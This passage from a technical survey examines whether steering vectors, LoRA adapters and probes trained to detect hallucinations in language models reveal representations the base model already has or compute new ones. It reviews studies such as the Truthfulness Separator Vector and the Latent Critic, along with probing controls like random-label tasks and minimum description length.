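With a different frozen unit, the vector does amplify an existing difference. Suppose the state has a coordinate t that is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the frozen unit computes ReLU(10t − 10), which is 0 for both classes. Adding 1 to t makes the unit output 10 for the first class and 0 for the second, so a difference of 1 in the input becomes a difference of 10 in the output. Given enough data, a linear probe on the original states would already have found t, whereas in the sign-agreement example it would have stayed at chance. The first thing to check is therefore how a linear probe performs on the unsteered states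 at the layer where the vector is added.

### The Truthfulness Separator Vector

Seongheon Park and colleagues used this principle to build a hallucination detector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, described in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. The model first answers a question normally. The question and answer then go through the model again, with λv added at one layer, at every token position. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they used layer 9 and λ = 5, which leaves more than twenty frozen layers above. The detector takes the last token's hidden state at the final layer and scales it to length 1 to get a vector r.

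Each class has a prototype, μ_T for truthful and μ_H for hallucinated, which is also a vector of length 1. The method assumes that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round Gaussian cloud. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ·r), so it is highest at the prototype, and κ, here 10, sets how tightly the points cluster. With the same κ and equal weight for both classes, the probability that an answer is truthful is

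p(T | r) = exp(κ μ_T·r) / [exp(κ μ_T·r) + exp(κ μ_H·r)] = σ(κ(μ_T − μ_H)·r)

which is a linear probe with weights κ(μ_T − μ_H) and no bias. The whole detector therefore has the composite form above.

The training loss is the average of −log p(correct class | r). Gradient descent backpropagates through the frozen layers but updates only v. The prototypes follow a moving average instead. Each update keeps 99% of the old prototype, adds 1% of the current class mean and rescales the result to length 1. Both v and the prototypes start from random values.

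The first stage of training makes 20 passes over the labelled examples, and the published algorithm updates the prototypes once per pass. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82, the prototypes still point mostly in their random starting directions at the end of that stage. Gradient descent has to find a vector that makes the frozen layers sort answers along a largely arbitrary line. The direction that separates the classes in the final layer is therefore no evidence that the base model had a "truth direction" there.

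On TruthfulQA the first stage uses 32 labelled answers. A second stage adds unlabelled ones, and the method has to guess their labels in realistic proportions. It treats this as an optimal transport problem, the problem of moving quantities from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. There are M unlabelled answers. Each has weight 1/M to divide between the two classes, and Q_{m,c} is the amount that answer m sends to class c. The method chooses Q to minimise

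−Σ Q_{m,c} log P_{m,c} − εH(Q)

where P_{m,c} is the detector's current probability for that class divided by M, and H(Q) is the entropy of the assignment. Two conditions apply. Each answer must send out exactly its own weight, and each class must receive a total that matches its share of the labelled examples. If 60% of the labelled answers are hallucinated, for example, the hallucinated class must receive 60% of the weight. The entropy term, with ε = 0.05, keeps the assignments soft and allows a fast solution by the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of a matrix in turn until both conditions roughly hold. The method keeps the 128 answers for which the assigned label and the detector's prediction agree best and trains for another 20 passes. On TruthfulQA, 95.3% of those assigned labels were right.

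The finished detector reached an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.855 when the same method had correct labels for the whole training pool of roughly 500 answers. The count of 32 labels slightly understates the data used, because Seongheon Park and colleagues also used 100 other question-answer pairs to choose the layer and settings. Still, the second stage clearly saves labelling work, since the score without it was 0.809.

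*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) adapts the method as a baseline. It keeps the same strength but uses a faster-moving average, and reports detection scores between about 68 and 80 out of 100.

### What the before-and-after plots show

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* opens with two plots of final-layer states for TruthfulQA test answers. The two classes overlap in the plot without the vector and form separate groups in the plot with it. Both plots use t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together when drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions.

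A t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how separate the original points are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a dataset with strongly separated clusters and one with arbitrarily weakly separated clusters can produce identical plots. This is because t-SNE weights point j as a neighbour of point i by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between them, divided by the sum of the same term over all points other than i. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term by exp(−C/2σ²), and this factor cancels. The plot therefore stays the same even when C is large enough to make all the points almost equally far apart.

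A plot can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues took two genuine clusters in a high-dimensional space and added a single point at their overall average, which made the clusters disappear from the plot. Overlap in a plot made before the vector was added is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacked the distinction. Answers also differ in topic, wording and length, and any of these could determine which points are neighbours.

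The "after" plot is better evidence than the "before" plot, but it describes the model with the vector added. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so if groups in a plot of test answers match the labels, neighbouring states must tend to share a label. The AUROC already shows that the steered states are informative, and the clusters are tight because the vector was trained to produce tight clusters.

The numerical baseline that goes with the plots has a similar weakness. Training the prototypes without any vector gave an AUROC of 0.522, close to chance. But those prototypes also start at random and move slowly, and even exact class means make a crude classifier when irrelevant variation is large. Seongheon Park and colleagues also report a much stronger baseline called SAPLMA, a small neural network that scored 0.782 when trained on unsteered states with the full set of labels. The vector's advantage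 over this stronger probe was 0.06, or 0.073 if both methods get all the labels, while the comparison with prototypes trained without it suggests an advantage of 0.32.

### What transfer between datasets shows

A vector and prototypes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained on TriviaQA. This is a good result for a detector, and it is evidence that the vector does not exploit a quirk of one dataset.

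The datasets may share features other than truthfulness, however. All the questions call for short answers, the same model answered them from the same kind of prompt, and the same automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer determined which answers were labelled truthful. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 on three question-answering datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NQ Open, are among the four that Seongheon Park and colleagues used. A detector that relied partly on length would transfer between them even if it did not detect truthfulness. The labelling method can also matter. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the separator vector's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751 with Llama but hardly changed with Qwen-2.5-7B (0.873 to 0.872).

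Transfer tends to fail when datasets have less in common. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained probes on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, and tested them on the question-answering set SQuAD. A linear probe's AUROC was 0.51. They also found that much of the apparent success within RAGTruth came from a shortcut. One of its tasks is to describe structured data, and most answers to that task contain hallucinations. A rule that flagged every answer to that task and nothing else scored 0.712, slightly better than SAPLMA's 0.704. They did not test the separator vector, so their results show only that transfer between similar datasets is weak evidence that a method generalizes.

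Even perfect transfer would show only how widely the detector's rule applies, not which part of the system supplied it. The sign-agreement vector works on any inputs where the relevant distinction is whether the two signs agree, although the base model never computed agreement. A distinction that the composite probe computes can be just as general as one the base model already had.

### The best case for each explanation

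The vector's small size suggests that it reveals existing structure. It has about 4,000 numbers and was trained with 32 labels. That is enough to memorise the labels but not to hold the facts needed to judge new questions, so if the detector tracks truth, those facts must come from the frozen weights. A probe of the unsteered states also scores 0.782, compared with 0.842 with the vector. That probe was nonlinear, but *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear versions of the same probe in 12 settings and found differences of at most 0.01. The signal also doesn't always depend on clues in how researchers built the benchmark. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) controlled for such clues and still found that supervised probes of frozen states scored about 0.91 on one set of freely written answers, though every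 method was near chance on another.

Work on mathematical reasoning points the same way. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning and kept all the model's weights frozen. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as retraining the entire model. A few added vectors seem unlikely to contain a method for solving word problems. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation rests on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. The sign-agreement example shows that this assumption is false in general, but it may still be roughly right for large trained models and tasks close to their training.

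The opposite case rests on how much a frozen network can do when only its biases change. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) that a network with one hidden layer of frozen random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, if the layer is wide enough and training can adjust each hidden unit's bias. The proof starts from a small network that computes the desired function. Among enough random units, some will resemble the ones in that small network, and large negative biases can switch off the rest. In an experiment, one random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks, with a different set of biases for each. Random weights contain no knowledge of any task, so success with frozen weights does not by itself show that a model already represented the task.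 The theorem does not apply directly to a steering vector, because it requires enormous width and a separate bias for every unit. A vector added to the residual stream instead shifts the thresholds of all later units together, through the same few thousand numbers.

Elsayed and colleagues came closer to the steering case, using frozen networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. They surrounded every small image with the same frame of trained pixels and arbitrarily assigned ten of the network's existing labels to the new task, so that "white shark" might mean three squares. With the right frame, six networks counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy. They also classified handwritten digits with at least 95% accuracy, and did about as well when the digits' pixels were shuffled to look like noise. A photograph classifier is unlikely to have already represented the classes of scrambled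 digits. But when the frames were trained for untrained versions of the six networks, five classified no more than 45% of digits correctly and one classified 93%. Training the networks had evidently given them something the frames relied on, probably general-purpose computation more than knowledge of digits.

Several findings about hallucination detectors fit both accounts. The separator vector works best in the early-middle layers, around layers 4 to 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, and less well near the top. Adding the vector early leaves more frozen layers after it, which could either amplify an existing signal or compute a new one. Mrykhin and Malykh's trained input vectors form a similar composite probe, and its advantage over a plain linear probe grew with the size of the frozen model on all three datasets tested. On TriviaQA, the advantage rose from 0.027 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.094 with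 8 billion and 0.113 with 32 billion. Larger models store more knowledge and also perform more computation that a trained vector could redirect.

Unsteered states already give 0.782, so most of what the separator vector's detector uses was probably available in the base model, although some of it may be answer length and other surface cues. The remaining 0.06 or 0.07 could come from better use of the same signal or from a comparison that the base model does not make. The signal that was already available may not be a record of the model's own guessing. Mrykhin and Malykh trained each detector on its own model's answers and tested it on other models' answers too. The best detector usually came from the largest model, even when a different model had written the answers. Such a detector can work by evaluating finished text, so its success does not show that the model represented an answer as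 false while writing it.

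## Adapters that make hallucinations separable

An adapter's additions depend on the input and usually enter at every layer, so an adapter can compute new features of the text more directly than a steering vector can. This makes it a stronger basis for a detector, but it also makes it harder to isolate what the base model contributes.

### What an adapter can compute

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. This dependence matters most in attention. A fixed vector can draw attention towards certain tokens, but by the same amount whichever token is attending. If an adapter changes the query and key matrices, the score that position i gives to position j becomes

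(W_q h_i + B_q A_q h_i)·(W_k h_j + B_k A_k h_j)

Multiplying this out gives the original score plus three new terms, one of which is (B_q A_q h_i)·(B_k A_k h_j). Training adjusts both factors, so it can make this term large whenever the two tokens match in some way, such as when i belongs to the date in a booking and j to a date in the user's message. The adapted value and output matrices then determine what position i receives from position j. Over a few layers, an adapter could learn to check whether the user gave a date, even if the base model doesn't do so.

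Trained adapters often use little of this freedom. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared LoRA with a "shift adapter", which adds one trained vector per layer, the same for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, mean accuracy was 0.620 without adaptation, 0.745 with rank-8 LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that when fine-tuned models generalise surprisingly far from their training data, LoRA has in many cases essentially learned to add a constant vector. In the mathematics experiments of Sinii and colleagues, however, steering vectors sometimes fell short of full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually closed the gap.

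Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the capacity for these tasks and that adding a constant vector only activates it. But they also trained models on arbitrary rules that no base model could already have learned, such as a letter cipher and a made-up table of words. The shift adapter learned these as well as LoRA did, so a constant vector can also store something new. They distinguish the two cases by checking whether the gain extends to inputs that weren't in the training data. That check would misclassify the sign-agreement vector from the previous section.

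They also measure how far a trained LoRA relies on input-dependent changes by replacing everything it adds at each matrix with the average over inputs and checking how much of the gain remains. On the 17 tasks, 85% of the gain remained, compared with 74% for the arbitrary rules. The same measurement would be informative for an adapter that detects hallucinations.

### The Latent Critic

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh call their adapter the Latent Critic. It labels each tool call as correct, as a call to the wrong tool, or as "ungrounded", meaning it contains details the user never gave. For ungrounded calls, it also identifies those details, such as the date.

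A large model, Qwen3.5-122B, played the user to produce the data. It had a complete goal, such as a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on a certain day, but revealed it piece by piece and kept a hidden list of what it had revealed. A call counted as ungrounded if the agent filled in a detail that was not yet on the list, unless the value appeared word for word in the user's messages or the large model judged on a second look that the conversation implied it. The automatic labels agreed with human ones 89% of the time, and a human annotator checked and corrected the labels in the test sets.

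Training used 16,000 examples from 5,000 scenarios. The in-distribution test came from 500 similar tasks with tools absent from training. The out-of-distribution test came from 200 scenarios in ToolAlpaca, a collection of real-world software interfaces in 50 categories.

When the system runs, the frozen base model writes the tool call as usual, while the model with the adapter attached processes the same tokens in parallel. The system discards the adapted model's predictions until the call is complete, then appends a special trigger token, after which the adapted model writes its label. The adapter has rank 64 and changes only the attention matrices (query, key, value and output). A mask excludes the conversation and the call from the training loss, leaving only the trigger token and the label. Removing the mask meant that the adapter also had to learn to write calls, and accuracy on ungrounded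 calls fell by 8%. Removing the trigger token reduced accuracy by 22%.

The AUROC scores for detecting ungrounded calls by Qwen3-4B were:

| Detector | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.670 | 0.731 |
| Linear probe, frozen states | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Two-layer probe, frozen states | 0.808 | 0.678 |
| Text-only judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Linear probe, adapted states | 0.944 | 0.915 |
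| Latent Critic's own labels | 0.966 | 0.925 |

The probes take the hidden state of the tool call's last token at layer 21, where the linear probe on frozen states did best. The judge is Qwen3.5-4B, a different model of similar size, with a LoRA adapter of the same rank trained on the same examples to give the same labels. The critic and the judge were also tested on wrong-tool calls, which the test for frozen-state probes left out. These calls made up 23% of the in-distribution set but only 3% of the out-of-distribution set, so the out-of-distribution column gives the fairer comparison.

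Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also compared separability layer by layer. The adapted states were no more separable than the base model's up to layer 14, but became much more separable from layer 15. A rank-4 adapter also separated the classes.

The results were weaker with a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B. In distribution, the critic scored 0.926, the judge 0.903 and the linear probe on frozen states 0.833. Out of distribution, they scored 0.649, 0.630 and 0.514, respectively.

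### Did the adapter restructure something that was already there?

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh conclude that the base model already had an internal signal of uncertainty and that the adapter restructured it so that a linear probe can use it on new kinds of data. Their main argument is that the two-layer probe, which can compute some nonlinear functions of a hidden state, did only slightly better than the linear probe on frozen states, while a linear probe on adapted states did very well. They take this as strong evidence that the adapter reshaped the representation and did not learn a complex classifier from scratch.

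But only the last step of a linear probe on adapted states is simple. The two-layer probe's failure, if anything, counts slightly against amplification. With 16,000 examples, it should have had a good chance of finding the distinction if that distinction had been present in the hidden state and needed only a little nonlinear processing to extract.

The failure is also weak evidence about the rest of the base model, because the probe used one token at one layer. The evidence that a date was missing might be in the states at the word "date", or spread over several tokens, and the base model might never copy it to the last token of the call. String matching, which only checks whether the values in the call appear in the conversation, beat both frozen-state probes out of distribution. Language models can copy a date from an earlier message, so they can evidently find matching text. The probes'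 low scores probably understate what the base model computes.

A readout that covers more tokens can do well on a related task. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had frozen models read documents, a question and another model's answer. They then trained a linear probe on the middle-layer states, averaged over all the answer's tokens, to detect answers with unsupported content. On RAGTruth, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 across four models. They scored at least 0.770 within each of the dataset's three tasks, which they could not have done by flagging everything from one task, the shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found. Restricting the probe to 512 directions cut the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01, which suggests that overfitting can hold back ordinary linear probes even with 15,000 examples.

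However, hallucinations can remain hard to detect from frozen states even when a detector uses more tokens. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes on the generating model's states scored only 0.543 to 0.574 at flagging individual hallucinated tokens. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence of states, scored about 0.63, still well below the 0.770 to 0.833 of a method that used no hidden states. A pooled probe on Qwen3-4B's tool calls could therefore succeed or fail.

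The rise at layer 15 fits both explanations. The adapter may amplify a signal that the base model produces at about that depth, or it may use features from the first 14 layers, such as which words are dates, to make a comparison of its own.

The rank-4 result is not decisive either. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh infer from it that the signal occupies a small subspace, which the adapter only has to isolate and enlarge. But if the adapter covers all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, as is usual, it still has almost 3 million trained parameters at rank 4. Adapter performance also often depends little on rank. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, going from rank 1 to rank 64 changed mean accuracy by only 0.003, and one vector per layer was enough even for an arbitrary cipher.

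### What patching the adapted model shows

The causal evidence comes from activation patching. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh ran the adapted model on a conversation containing an ungrounded call and saved the hidden state at the trigger token. They then ran it on a different conversation containing a grounded call and replaced the trigger token's state with the saved one. With this replacement, the critic labelled the grounded call "ungrounded" in 96% of cases. Patching at layers 0 to 20 had almost no effect, and the effect peaked at layer 32. They conclude that the critic's verdict depends on internal geometry and is independent of the surface text.

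A high figure in the late layers is almost inevitable. The model predicts the label from the state at the trigger token, so swapping that state after the last layer would copy the prediction exactly. A few layers earlier, the state usually already contains the verdict, and little computation remains that could change it. Patching would also flip the verdict of a judge that only compared the wording of the request and the call, because that verdict too would be stored in the state at the last token by the end.

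The experiment shows that the verdict reaches the trigger token at some point after layer 20. The tool call's last token already becomes more separable from layer 15, so one plausible explanation is that the adapted model reaches a verdict at the call's tokens and later moves it to the trigger token. These results don't extend to the base model, which was not trained to write a verdict after the trigger token and whose states nobody patched. Testing the base model would require intervening on its computation with no adapter attached and checking, for instance, whether it then asked for the date instead of inventing one.

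### What the judge's score implies

The judge scored 0.884 out of distribution without access to Qwen3-4B's hidden states. This is possible because Vijayvargiya and Lokesh label a call ungrounded if the conversation does not support it, so the conversation and the call are enough to determine the label. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes a model's "privileged knowledge", such as whether it managed to recall a fact, from features of an input that any model could extract. Whether a call is grounded is a feature of the second kind.

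Like the text-only judge, the critic reads only the text of the conversation and the call. It receives no hidden state from the base model that wrote the call. The critic and the base model share frozen weights, so the adapter may build on the same features, but the critic functions as another fine-tuned judge. Out of distribution, it beat the text-only judge by 0.041 with Qwen and by 0.019 with Llama, where each score had a bootstrap standard deviation of about 0.03. The judge is built on a different base model, so even the clearer advantage with Qwen could come from a base model better suited to the task rather than from access to internal signals.

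The timing of the critic's judgments is not evidence of private access either. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh inserted the trigger token early, the critic's average probability for "ungrounded" was about 20% before the call began and 95% just after the agent had written the name of the invented parameter. The agent had not yet written the value, but anyone reading the conversation could already see that the user had not supplied one.

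"Uncertainty" also seems to be the wrong word for what the critic detects. The entropy of the base model's own token predictions, a standard measure of uncertainty, gave an AUROC of 0.485 out of distribution, slightly below chance. Qwen3-4B often invented details with high confidence.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh attribute many of the critic's errors to failures in the base model that corrupt its internal signal. But with Llama, the text-only judge's score fell from 0.903 to 0.630 under the same shift in data, even though that judge does not use the internal signal. It seems more likely that something about those calls made them hard to judge from the text.

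A good detection score is therefore no evidence that the base model represented the date as invented. The model may still have done so, since a property can be both obvious from the text and represented inside the model that wrote it.

### The best reply, and the missing controls

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh still have a good case for the more modest claim that something in the base model's states was linearly related to grounding. The linear probe on frozen states scored 0.782 on tools absent from its training, well above both chance and string matching. The critic also doesn't seem to depend on simple cues such as length. Its advantage over the judge held in every length quartile of the test set, and its errors were almost uncorrelated with the output features the researchers examined.

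The transfer to ToolAlpaca supports them too. An attention-only adapter trained on 16,000 examples could hardly have learned English, dates and the meaning of software parameters from scratch, so most of that knowledge must come from the base model. In *3D Cell Morphology--Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (2026), the base vision model was untrained, and a rank-8 adapter on its attention matrices reduced the training loss but left every downstream test at chance. This is a single case from another field, but it agrees with the mostly weak results that Elsayed and colleagues got from untrained networks. Still, a base model can have all the knowledge needed for a comparison without making the comparison.

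In their appendices, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh check for effects of length, difficulty and string matching. They do not report a critic trained on random labels or one attached to an untrained language model. They also do not report a text-only judge built on Qwen3-4B itself, a frozen-state probe that pools several tokens or layers, patching of the base model, or a test with the adapter's input-dependent part removed. They do not run the critic on tool calls written by other models either, though this would be easy to run because the critic only needs text. If the critic did equally well on another model's calls, its success could not depend on a private record of how the call came about.

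### LoRA probes for hallucinated entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did run that test on a similar detector, which flags invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. A linear probe scores every token from its hidden state about 95% of the way up the network, and the highest score within a name or date is the score for the whole item. The LoRA version trains the same probe together with adapters in the layers below it.

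Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each item by searching the web. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling process caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items, so the labels are somewhat noisy.

On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.8535 and the LoRA probe 0.8938. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions held out of training, the scores were 0.8560 and 0.8960. The adapter added about 0.04 on both, compared with 0.30 for the Latent Critic's adapted states on ToolAlpaca. Here, most of the information needed for detection is already linearly decodable from the frozen model, even on questions of a new kind. The adapter's small improvement may come from reducing noise or from some extra computation.

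Training an adapter for detection can damage the model's writing. To prevent this, Obeso and colleagues minimised

(1 − λ)L_probe + λL_KL

where L_probe measures detection errors and L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted and original models' predictions. At each token position this divergence is

Σ p_new(t) log [p_new(t) / p_old(t)]

summed over all possible next tokens t, and L_KL is its average over positions. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. Without the penalty, the divergence was 0.1048, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With λ = 0.5, the divergence was 0.0046, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, and the detector's AUROC was 0.8898, so it kept about 90% of the adapter's gain.

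This shows that better detection does not require a model that writes differently, so a single adapted model can write and monitor its own output at once. It does not show that the adapter merely exposes what the model already represented, because the penalty applies to predictions and hidden states can still change. The adapter could compute an entirely new feature and store it as a change too small to affect the predictions much, which a probe could still pick up by giving it a large weight. Alternatively, the layers above the probe could cancel a change before it reaches the output. Nearly unchanged outputs even suggest that whatever the adapter adds has little influence on what the model writes.

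Obeso and colleagues did notice a change in behaviour when they used a weak penalty of a different kind and moved the probe to the final layer. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B again gave a wrong name for a referee, but added that it could not confirm the answer. They present their examples as anecdotes. The adapter may have connected an existing signal to the model's wording, or it may have taught the model to be more cautious in general.

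The probes also worked on other models' text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers and tested it on answers from the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. As with Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors, probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the answer, though larger models also have larger adapters. So the probes seem mainly to check finished statements against the knowledge in their own model's weights. At most a small part of the score can depend on a record that the model made something up while writing.

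Asking the models directly worked much less well. When Obeso and colleagues asked whether a given sentence from a long answer contained a hallucination, the yes-or-no replies gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68, and training a LoRA adapter to reply correctly helped only slightly. Rathmayr and colleagues also found that their probes outperformed direct questioning of the same frozen models by at least 0.166. A model's poor answers are therefore weak evidence that its hidden states don't distinguish hallucinations from other content. Fine-tuned judges also may not always do well, even though the Latent Critic's text-only judge did.

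### Fine-tuning without error labels

The adapters discussed so far learned from labels that marked the errors. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong answers become easier to detect when adapters learn only to answer questions. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on each of three question-answering datasets, using LoRA and two of its variants.

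Adapters often improved detectors that use only the model's outputs, by up to about 0.14 in AUROC, although accuracy at answering rose by only a few percentage points. One such detector, semantic entropy, samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Results for linear probes depended on the dataset. On TriviaQA, the probes improved in all nine combinations of model and method, by 0.0003 to 0.056, but on NQ-Open they got worse in all nine. On SQuAD, they improved for two of the models and got worse for the third.

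Xu Hu and colleagues attribute the gains in output-based detection to more uniform answers. If a model sometimes replies with a name and sometimes with a paragraph, its samples can look inconsistent even when they all contain the right answer. To test this explanation, they put examples of short answers in one unmodified model's prompt. On NQ-Open, the answers became shorter but varied more in length, and detection did not improve. On SQuAD, the prompt made lengths more uniform, and detection improved. Fine-tuning can therefore make errors easier to detect without making the hidden states encode correctness more clearly.

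Fine-tuning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the probes on the base and adapted models are detecting different sets of errors, and their results should be compared with some caution. Even so, if low-rank adaptation generally brought out an error signal that models already had, the probes should have improved more consistently. The Latent Critic's large gains probably depend on its error labels.

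## Controls for what the probe or adapter learned by itself

A probe or adapter trained on labelled examples can score well without showing how the base model represents a property. It may have memorised which words go with which labels, or learned the task from generic features that even an untrained network provides. It may also respond to a difference between the texts that is unrelated to the property. By 2021, researchers studying how language models represent grammar had developed controls for these possibilities, and studies from 2026 still use adapted versions. The original controls were designed for probes on frozen models and need some changes before they can test an adapter.

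### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. If a probe can identify the word "dog" from its hidden state, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun. Its accuracy then reveals little about whether ELMo represents nouns.

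Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might get the adverb tag and keep it in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these assignments, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
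|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, so the larger probe's score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably fix this. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped considerably and barely lowered the score on the real tags.

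Each word must keep the same random tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence of "dog" got a new random tag, even a huge probe would score near chance on the test sentences, because nothing it learned would carry over to them. As Belinkov points out, the control is therefore hard to use for properties of whole sentences, which rarely repeat.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoided this problem by assigning the random labels to positions. They had a model reason in writing, then copied single hidden states from that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, across 25 tasks. But early states recover the answer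 more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating a state's position in the reasoning.

One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and probes trained on these labels reached AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.60. A stricter control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe that only estimates position would do as well as before. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored 0.55 and 0.53, which leaves a mean selectivity of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though only 0.042 for one of them. Position therefore explains little of the result. However, the shuffle also breaks the link between labels and questions, so a probe that only detected easy questions would pass this control too.

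Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control tasks do not measure what a probe can learn without help from the representation, although that is their purpose. Besides ordinary probes, they trained a prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens, placed before the text, to make a frozen GPT-2 output the right tag. They then repeated everything on a GPT-2 with random weights.

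| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2, random tags (%) | Untrained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Untrained GPT-2, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

For all three methods, accuracy on random tags was much lower with the untrained GPT-2 than with the trained one, so memorising the tags does not depend only on the probe. Training evidently makes it easier to identify a word from its hidden state, which helps with memorisation. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words. This may explain why Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second (26.0 against 31.4), despite being slightly more accurate (97.2% against 96.6%).

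The control is still useful, although the objection limits what selectivity can show. If a probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Comparing selectivity between layers or models is riskier, because word identity may be easier to read from one than from the other.

### How many labels the probe needs

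Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for this. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

She sends them in blocks. For the first block, of t₁ labels, she uses a plain code that costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, at a cost of −log₂p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

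L = t₁log₂K − Σ log₂p(label | hidden state)

where the sum covers every label after the first block, and each p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and one property becomes predictable after 100 examples. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode and the other 900 take 0.1 bits each, for a total of 100 + 90 = 190 bits. Another property reaches the same final accuracy only after 800 examples, for a total of 800 + 20 = 820 bits. Final accuracy would not distinguish the two properties.

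Voita and Titov compared accuracy with code length on the part-of-speech control task. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). At the next layer, the random tags had an accuracy of 91.9% and a code length of 515 kilobits, compared with 97.5% and 96 kilobits for the real tags. Across ten sizes and types of probe, accuracy at the lowest layer ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while code length always ranked them correctly.

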